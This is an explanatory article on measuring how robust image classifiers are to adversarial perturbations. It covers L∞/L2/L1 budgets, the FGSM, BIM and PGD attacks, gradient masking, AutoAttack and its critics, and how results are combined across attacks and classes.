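# Robustness of image classifiers to several adversarial attack types, overall and class by class

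## What is an adversarial attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for a small change to the image that makes the classifier assign a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks the same as the original. Researchers have known of the problem for more than a decade. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

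Research papers usually report a model's robustness as the percentage of test images it still labels correctly under one type of attack. That single figure doesn't show how accurate the model is under other kinds of change, or which classes it mislabels. For example, a model might label pictures correctly when faint noise covers the whole image but fail when someone rotates them by a few degrees, and it might do well on trucks but badly on cats.

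### Images, losses and gradients

A neural network classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, measure 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture is 3,072 numbers. The network turns these numbers into one score per class, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the class with the highest probability.

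The loss is a number for how wrong that answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each input number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. (Training relies on a different gradient, the one with respect to the network's internal weights, and uses it to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to push the loss up.)

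Suppose a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, and the slopes have an average size of only 0.03. An attacker moves each of the 3,072 numbers by 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the slopes stay constant, the loss rises by about 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.031, or 2.9. The probability of "cat" drops to 0.05, so some other class must have a higher probability, although a person would still see a cat in the picture.

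Those are round numbers for illustration, and real networks do not have constant slopes. But ordinary networks are this fragile. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of test, includes a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under attack with the same size limit as in the cat example.

### How large may the change be?

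Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual numbers. A norm boils this list down to one size, and three norms dominate the field:

- L∞ is the largest single change, ignoring sign.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring sign.

Suppose an attacker changes only three numbers in an image, by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02. The L∞ norm of this perturbation is 0.02. The squares add up to 0.0009, so the L2 norm is 0.03. The L1 norm is 0.05. The budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation is allowed to have. The table below shows the same calculation for two other perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, alongside commonly used budgets.

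| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers change by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| One number changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 3,072 numbers change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| *Common CIFAR-10 budget* | *8/255 (0.031)* | *0.5* | *12* |

The fraction 8/255 comes from the way image files store colour. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others.

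Changing every number in an image by 8/255 just fits the L∞ budget, but it is more than three times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget. Changing a single number by 0.5 fits the L2 and L1 budgets but is sixteen times the L∞ budget. So resistance to attacks within one budget does not guarantee resistance to attacks within the others.

The budgets are conventions. *RobustBench*, the paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that introduced the leaderboard, uses budgets that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same. These are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The L1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020).

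Some changes do not fit this scheme. Shifting a photograph two pixels to the left is barely noticeable, but wherever a dark edge moves over a bright background, the stored value changes by far more than 8/255. Researchers instead limit rotations by a maximum angle and translations (shifts) by a maximum distance. The images these limits allow do not form a norm ball, which is the set of all images whose pixel values are within a given distance of the original's. Any norm ball that includes a shifted copy also includes the half-and-half blend of that copy and the original, which looks like a double exposure and which no shift or rotation would normally produce.

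### Perturbation types and attack algorithms

All changes within L∞ distance 8/255 form one perturbation type. All rotations up to a certain angle form another. An attack algorithm is a procedure for searching such a set for an adversarial example. The literature is loose with the word "attack" and uses it for both, which causes a good deal of confusion. ("Perturbation model" and "threat model" are common names for the perturbation type, although a threat model also covers what the attacker knows.)

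Three of the best-known algorithms, FGSM, BIM and PGD, usually search the same L∞ set with different amounts of computation. Running all three on a model searches that set more thoroughly, but it doesn't test robustness to rotations or to L1 changes that fall outside the L∞ budget.

Algorithms also differ in the access they need. White-box attacks use full knowledge of the network, and most follow its gradients. Query-only black-box attacks submit images and use the classifier's outputs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that such attacks can run against a classifier behind an online service if the service returns scores or probabilities. Some versions need only the final label. Croce and colleagues consider gradient-free attacks weaker in general, as one would expect given that they use less information.

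Attacks that only query the network are still worth running, because gradients can be misleading. Croce and colleagues describe one defended network on which a query-only method, Square Attack, brought accuracy more than ten points lower than gradient-based attacks had. An attacker with less information should not do better than one with more. When this happens, the likely reason is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients point attacks in useless directions and make it look more robust than it is. When Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

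### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images.

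Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run attacks on the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, which in practice rules it out for networks of useful size. Each successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, so the measured accuracy can't be too low. It can be too high, because a better attack might have succeeded where these failed.

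For example, one network near the top of the leaderboard uses MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation after training. It scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard bundle of four attacks. A stronger attack, adapted to the extra operation, lowered the same network's score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and lists this one as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench uses the lowest known score and lists it second.

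Certification proves mathematically that no allowed perturbation can change the label a classifier gives an image, which yields a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network on the leaderboard, this lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound, measured under attack, is 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and for most models the proven bound is far too low to be of much use.

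### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples. Maini and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ the loss and Δ the perturbation type. The inner maximum finds the allowed change that raises the loss most on each image, and the outer part chooses weights that keep even that worst loss low. The training program alternates between attacking a batch of images with the current network, usually by PGD, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the results. Because PGD only approximates the worst case, this procedure does not formally guarantee robustness. Maini and colleagues add that it does give robustness in practice, at least to the perturbation type used in training.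 This does not establish how the model behaves under other types.

TRADES, a 2019 variant by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images.

Both methods remain effective. The CIFAR-10 network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, which made PGD training the standard, still has 44.04% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, and the TRADES network has 53.08%. However, robust training reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with conventionally trained networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images.

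### Test collections and current scores

Four image collections account for most of the research.

| Collection | Content | Numbers per image | Classes | Test images per class | Usual L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey | 784 | 10 | About 1,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 3,072 | 10 | 1,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs | 3,072 | 100 | 100 | 8/255 |
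| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs | 150,528 (typical) | 1,000 | 50 | 4/255 |

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Attacks on MNIST can use a perturbation limit nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 because MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, and a grey smudge does not turn a 3 into an 8. Researchers test ImageNet classifiers on the validation set, which has 50,000 images according to CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K* page.

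The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2026 is a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The CIFAR-100 leader reaches 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack. For ImageNet, Bunzel gives the top figures as 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust, for a MeanSparse model. The robust figure may well be too high, because all three MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR leaderboards lost between two and just over three points when attacked with a method suited to their design. The ImageNet score also isn't directly comparable to the CIFAR ones, since the attack budget is half as large.

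The newest model on any of the boards dates from 2024, and higher results exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% accuracy against L∞ attacks on ImageNet, then a record, with a network of one billion parameters and a training set of one billion images.

These scores are all averages over classes, and some come from small samples. For example, Reznik and colleagues report a score of 62.3% under AutoAttack for a robust ImageNet network, measured on 1,000 random images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so that is about one image per class.

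## Do FGSM, BIM and PGD test different things?

FGSM, BIM and PGD usually search the same L∞ set, so they test robustness to the same threat at three levels of difficulty. Many robustness tables give each attack its own row, but doing well in all three rows doesn't show that a model can withstand three separate threats.

### The three update rules

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, ℓ for the loss and ε for the L∞ budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

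$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, so every number with a nonzero slope moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The previous section's attack on the cat photograph used FGSM. If the slopes were constant, no other change within the budget could raise the loss more. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks have nearly constant slopes because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In one test on handwritten digits, a maxout network (a design popular at the time) mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

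The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step at a smaller size. Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio proposed it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Clipping sets any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit. The gain over FGSM comes from measuring the slopes again after every step. Kurakin and his co-authors set the step size α to one colour level out of 255, and the number of steps to ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever is smaller. For a budget of eight levels, that gives ten steps, two more than the eight needed to reach the limit.

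Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an older optimisation method that takes a gradient step, then moves to the nearest allowed point. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In the L∞ case, clipping gives the nearest allowed point, so the update rule is the same as BIM's. But PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and it often restarts from several such points. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs does.

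Papers use these names differently, though. Maini and colleagues give the BIM rule and note that the literature typically calls it PGD. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the name PGD whether the search starts at the original image or at a random point near it. A row labelled "PGD" therefore means little without the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. For example, Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts per attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all their models.

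PGD also works with other norms, and then it searches a different set of perturbations. For L2, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation if it has grown too long. For L1, the steepest step changes only the number with the largest slope, which makes the search very slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, avoided this by changing all the numbers whose slopes rank above a chosen percentile. FGSM and L∞ PGD are therefore two algorithms that test the same perturbation type, while L1 PGD applies the PGD algorithm to a different type.

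### An example with one number

Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is δ − δ² plus a constant. The slope is 1 − 2δ, which equals 1 at the starting point δ = 0, so increasing δ from there raises the loss at first.

FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1, where the loss is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as at the start. BIM with a step of 0.25 moves to 0.25, where the slope is still positive, and then to 0.5, where the slope is zero and the search stops. The loss at 0.5 is 0.25, the highest value in the interval.

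PGD might start at δ = −0.9. Five steps of 0.25 take it to 0.35, and a sixth takes it to 0.6, past the peak. The slope is now negative, so the next step leads back to 0.35, and the search alternates between these two points for as long as it runs. The highest loss it reaches is 0.24, slightly below BIM's. A random start doesn't help when the loss has a single peak, but it can when there are several, because a search from the original image may get stuck on a low one.

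FGSM missed the loss of 0.25, although it was within the interval that all three attacks could search. Anyone who measured accuracy only under FGSM would have counted this model as robust.

### What order should the results come in?

A more thorough search should find more adversarial examples, so accuracy should fall from FGSM to BIM to PGD, and fall further with more steps or restarts. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tested a network that compares each image with one typical example per class. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.2, the network's accuracy was about 81% under FGSM and about 53% under PGD with 40 steps and one random start.

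The gap can be far larger. Maini and colleagues published separate results for each attack they ran, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The table below gives their figures for L∞ attacks on six networks, each trained against PGD in one norm. The budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Two rows show PGD, one using their own version and the other using the version in Foolbox, a public library of attacks. The momentum method is a variant of BIM that averages the current gradient with earlier ones.

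| Accuracy (%) under | MNIST, L∞-trained | MNIST, L2-trained | MNIST, L1-trained | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, L2-trained | CIFAR-10, L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.9 | 68.3 | 6.4 | 57.4 | 43.4 | 12.7 |
| PGD, own version | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 92.1 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 52.3 | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Momentum method | 92.3 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 30.4 | 0.7 |

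The L2-trained MNIST network is 68.3% accurate under FGSM and 0.4% accurate under PGD. It has almost no L∞ robustness, but a researcher who tested only FGSM would have reported that its robustness was decent. The L∞-trained network's accuracy is less than five points lower under PGD than under FGSM.

In the last two columns, the L2-trained and L1-trained CIFAR-10 networks appear 5 and 17 points more accurate under the team's own PGD than under FGSM. An attack with 100 steps and ten restarts should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack. The Foolbox version of PGD lowers the same two networks' accuracy to 28.5% and 0.6%, so their higher accuracy under the team's PGD came from a failure of that particular search, not from general resistance to PGD.

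If FGSM fools a classifier more often than a stronger attack such as PGD, that is a reason to distrust the stronger attack's result. On a single image, FGSM can by chance find an adversarial example that PGD steps past, so a gap of a few images in a thousand means little. Larger gaps can come from too few steps, a badly chosen step size, a bug, or gradient masking.

The attack may also be maximizing the wrong function. Khan and colleagues made this mistake in early experiments. They had trained their network with a penalty on oversensitivity to small changes, and they accidentally left the penalty in the loss that the attack maximized. This weakened the attack and made the network seem much more robust than it was.

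The CIFAR-10 results contain another inconsistency. Maini and colleagues also give a combined figure for all L∞ attacks, which counts an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack in the group. If the images and runs are the same, this figure can't be higher than the accuracy under any single attack in the group. For the L∞-trained network, however, the combined figure is 50.7%, while the accuracy under their own PGD alone is 50.3%. Either the two numbers come from different runs or different images, or one is a misprint. The difference is four images in 1,000 and changes none of the paper's conclusions, but the same check works on any table that lists both kinds of figure.

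### Threshold filters and missing gradients

The L∞-trained MNIST network from the same experiments looks surprisingly robust to L2 changes under PGD, with 68.8% accuracy at a budget of 2, although it was not trained on such changes. Under the Boundary Attack with the same budget, its accuracy is only 18.2%. The gap is larger for L1 changes with a budget of 10, where accuracy is 61.8% under PGD and 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack.

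Both of the more successful attacks use only the network's output label, not its gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original in small random steps that keep the label wrong. The Pointwise Attack starts from a noisy, misclassified image and resets pixels to their original values wherever the label stays wrong. These methods are usually weaker than PGD. The L2-trained network fits this pattern, with 81.4% accuracy under the Boundary Attack and 69.2% under L2 PGD. Only the L∞-trained network shows such a large reversal.

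Tramèr and Boneh looked for the cause inside an L∞-trained MNIST network and found it in the first layer. Training had produced filters that pass on a pixel only if it is brighter than the L∞ budget:

$$z = \max\big(0,\; a\,(x - \varepsilon)\big), \qquad a > 0$$

Most pixels in MNIST are black, with the value 0. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, and the filter still outputs zero, so it is a real defence against L∞ noise. But an L2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels fully white, and an L1 budget of 10 is enough for ten. Those pixels pass the filter and can change the label.

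PGD has trouble finding them because it relies on gradients. The filter outputs zero for a black pixel and still outputs zero if the pixel becomes slightly brighter, so the gradient is exactly zero. The loss begins to change only when the pixel reaches the threshold, so the gradient at the starting point doesn't show that brightening a background pixel would help. An attack that starts from a mislabelled image and moves back towards the original doesn't depend on this gradient.

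L∞ PGD is not misled in the same way, because the pixels it gets no gradient for are mostly ones it couldn't push over the threshold anyway. So the same network can have reliable gradients for one perturbation type and masked gradients for another. Maini and colleagues examined the filters of several MNIST networks and found that those with many thresholding filters were often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. But the number of these filters did not consistently predict how much masking there was, so counting them can't replace running the attacks.

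Tramèr and Boneh also found that their L∞-trained network had a lower training loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks they had trained on those attacks. Hiding the gradient thus lowered the training loss more than becoming robust did, and the L1 and L2 networks were robust only because their training had not arrived at this solution. When they trained one network on all three norms at once, it learned the threshold trick.

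### Models that learn to beat one attack

Adversarial training rewards a network for low loss on the examples the attack produces. That loss can be low because the network is robust, or because training has distorted the loss surface so that the attack produces harmless examples.

FGSM makes this second way easy because it always changes every input by the full budget. In the one-number example, the loss at δ = 1 is the same as on the unchanged image, so training on FGSM examples would not remove the peak at 0.5. A network with 3,072 inputs has many more ways to develop a loss like this. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named the result catastrophic overfitting in 2020. During training with FGSM, accuracy under PGD first rises, then quickly falls to almost zero. Accuracy under FGSM stays high, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the problem.

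Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described a related effect, label leaking, in their work on large-scale adversarial training. FGSM computes its step from the correct label by a simple, fixed method, so the perturbation contains information about that label, and a network trained on enough FGSM examples can learn to use it. Label leaking shows up as higher accuracy on the attacked images than on the clean ones. A worst-case search could not produce this result, because it is always allowed to leave an image unchanged. Attacks that compute the step from the network's predicted label avoid the leak.

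Training with FGSM can still work if developers guard against the collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter started each FGSM step from a random point, and they suggested checking accuracy under PGD during training and stopping when it drops. Croce and Hein later tested the resulting CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and measured 43.21% accuracy, close to the 44.04% for Madry's PGD-trained network, although FGSM training takes a fraction of the computation.

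Training with PGD doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks either. The L1-trained CIFAR-10 network of Maini and colleagues has 73.3% clean accuracy and keeps 69.1% under L1 PGD, the attack used in its training, so it seems almost perfectly robust by that test. Under the Pointwise Attack with the same L1 budget, its accuracy is 8.4%.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 so many published defences had failed under closer testing that it was hard to tell which ones worked. Croce and Hein traced much of the problem to PGD itself and built AutoAttack, which needs no tuning.

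They identified the fixed step size as one fault. On robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PGD stopped making progress after a few steps for nearly every step size they tried, so running it for 1,000 steps did not prove the search was thorough. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. In the one-number example, this would end the bouncing between 0.35 and 0.6. A half-size step back from 0.6 leads to 0.475, where the loss is 0.249.

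The other fault lay in the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and at some point the computer rounds it to exactly zero. A network can reach that point without being any more robust. Suppose its three highest class scores are 10, 8 and 4. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decision, but the top probability becomes indistinguishable from 1 and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein demonstrated this in the other direction on a published CIFAR-10 network: dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better. They also proposed a loss that ignores the scale, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a class score):

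$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here c is the score of the correct class, w is the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4, the result is −2/6, or about −0.33. Scores of 1,000, 800 and 400 give the same result. The value is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

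AutoAttack combines these parts with two existing methods:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses only the network's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

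AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. In a test of 49 published networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its developers had used a form of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which might explain a little of the difference for the other networks but is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points.

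The individual results show why testing with one attack isn't enough. The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attack, each labelled with the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Network | Clean (%) | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
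| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On Madry's network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point and the gradient-free one is weaker, as one would expect when gradients are informative. On Pang's network, a test with cross-entropy alone would suggest 89.48% robust accuracy, but the true figure is zero. On Xiao's network, FAB has no effect and Square Attack is the strongest. Across all 49 networks, the targeted DLR attack is the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. The other three each fall behind by 59 points or more on at least one network.

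The loss mattered more than the step rule. With cross-entropy, the best standard form of PGD left 43 L∞-trained networks with an average accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD lowered this only to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

The gradient of a network with random components changes from one run to the next, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every step, except on a family of three networks in which the randomness had little influence. In all nine tests of networks with random components, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. In one test with averaged gradients, accuracy fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

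### Objections and alternatives

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test. The MeanSparse networks described earlier show why it isn't sufficient, since an attack designed around their extra operation was more effective than AutoAttack. Other critics object to using AutoAttack as a standard at all.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the benchmark's L∞ perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect them. They trained a detector on the frequency patterns of clean and attacked images, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, the best detector that saw only the images caught every AutoAttack image in the sample. With DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change,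 53% of attacks succeeded. On ImageNet, AutoAttack became easier to detect as image resolution rose, so Lorenz and colleagues doubt that CIFAR-10 results apply to larger images.

This is a fair point about practical attacks, but it has little to do with AutoAttack, because FGSM, BIM and PGD images were just as easy to detect on CIFAR-10. All of these attacks may make the largest change allowed even when a much smaller one would work, and tiny changes were enough to fool the classifiers in the experiment, which had no adversarial training. Every attack needs larger changes to fool a robust classifier, and those might be easier to detect. The experiment also didn't test attacks that try to evade the detector, as a real attacker who knew about it would.

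Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) raise three objections to AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers*. It measures accuracy at only one perturbation budget, although the ranking of two networks can reverse at another. It doesn't estimate how far its result is from the worst case. Its amount of computation is fixed by design, so a tester can't run it longer to get a more thorough test.

They propose ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Such an attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than for any adversarial example within a given budget. If the smallest one it finds for an image has size 0.02, the image counts as correct for every budget below 0.02 and as wrong from there on. Running the attack once on each image therefore yields a curve of accuracy against budget. As with any attack, the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

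To build the ensembles, Scionis and colleagues ran a pool of seven attack methods on 17 robust networks. A selection procedure then added attacks one at a time, choosing the one that brought the combined curve closest to the whole pool's curve relative to the computation it used. They repeated this with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image, then compared the resulting ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used in the selection.

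| Perturbation type | Networks (of 13) where the largest ensemble equals or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | The same at the standard budget | Average difference at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points in the ensemble's favour |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points in the ensemble's favour |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points in AutoAttack's favour |

The comparison over whole curves somewhat favours the ensembles, because it uses the best result from their own pool as the reference and interpolates the AutoAttack curve linearly between ten budgets. The figures at the standard budget are more direct, and they suggest a real improvement over AutoAttack for L2 and a smaller one for L1. For L∞ at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, the setting that most papers report, AutoAttack is still slightly better, and it never needed more than about 6,700 passes per image on these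 networks.

The objection to testing at a single budget is stronger in some settings than in others. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Under L∞ attacks on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places. But Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that changed order under L∞ at a budget above the standard one.

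Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool uses gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool can't fairly test defences that hide gradients. On a network like Xiao's, where Square Attack found more adversarial examples than any gradient-based method, their ensembles could overestimate accuracy at every budget. The selection procedure could also include gradient-free attacks, but they have not yet added any.

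## How are results for several attacks and classes combined?

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. This is one of three common ways to combine the results of several attacks into a single figure, and the three can give widely different figures for the same classifier.

Suppose a test set has six images, three of cats and three of trucks, and the classifier labels all six correctly before any attack. Attacks A, B and C each fool it on two images.

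| Image | Class | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Correct under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | Wrong | Correct | Correct | No |
| 2 | Cat | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | No |
| 3 | Cat | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| 4 | Truck | Correct | Correct | Wrong | No |
| 5 | Truck | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 6 | Truck | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| **Accuracy** | | **67%** | **67%** | **67%** | **33%** |

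- Average-attack accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under each attack, here 67%.
- Worst single-attack accuracy is the lowest of those accuracies, also 67%.
- Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack. Only images 5 and 6 qualify, so it is 33%.

An attacker who can pick the best attack for each image fools this classifier on four images out of six, twice as many as any one attack does.

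In symbols, let c be 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. With N images, the last two figures are:

$$\text{worst single} = \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i,a} \qquad\qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_a c_{i,a}$$

Worst single-attack accuracy averages over images and then takes the minimum over attacks. Union accuracy does the same two steps in the opposite order, taking the minimum over attacks for each image and then averaging over images.

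### Averaging over attacks or over perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh define their combined figures for perturbation types, not attack algorithms. Write R(S) for the adversarial risk, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy against changes in the set S. For perturbation types S₁ to Sₙ, they define:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(S_i) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{max}} = R(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

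The corresponding accuracies are 1 − R_avg and 1 − R_max. Tramèr and Boneh consider R_avg the clearest measure of trade-offs between perturbation types, and R_max more natural for security, because an attacker may choose a different type for each image. R_max does not cover combined perturbations, such as a small rotation with faint noise, unless the evaluator adds them as a further type.

Both definitions assume a perfect search of each set. In practice, Tramèr and Boneh ran several attacks per type and kept the worst result for each image. One of their MNIST networks had accuracies of 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% under three separate L1 attacks, but it classified only 53.9% of the images correctly under all three. Its average accuracy is 63.0% over the L∞, L2 and L1 types, but would be 73.3% over the eight individual attacks. Its accuracy against the union of all eight is 49.9%. Readers can therefore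 learn little from a reported average unless the paper specifies what was averaged.

### How far apart can the figures be?

Union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any one attack, because an image that counts towards the union is correct under all of them. It is lowest when the attacks succeed on entirely different images, so that their error rates add up. If eₐ is the error rate under attack a, then:

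$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_a e_a\Big) \;\le\; \text{union accuracy} \;\le\; \min_a\,(1 - e_a)$$

In the six-image example, each attack has an error rate of one third, so the union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. It would be 67% if all three attacks fooled the classifier on the same two images, and 0% if each attack fooled it on a different pair.

Accuracy under each attack can exceed union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, by nearly 100 percentage points. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case where each attack succeeds on a single, different image. With 100 attacks and 100 images, accuracy is 99% under each attack, but union accuracy is zero because every image is misclassified under one of them.

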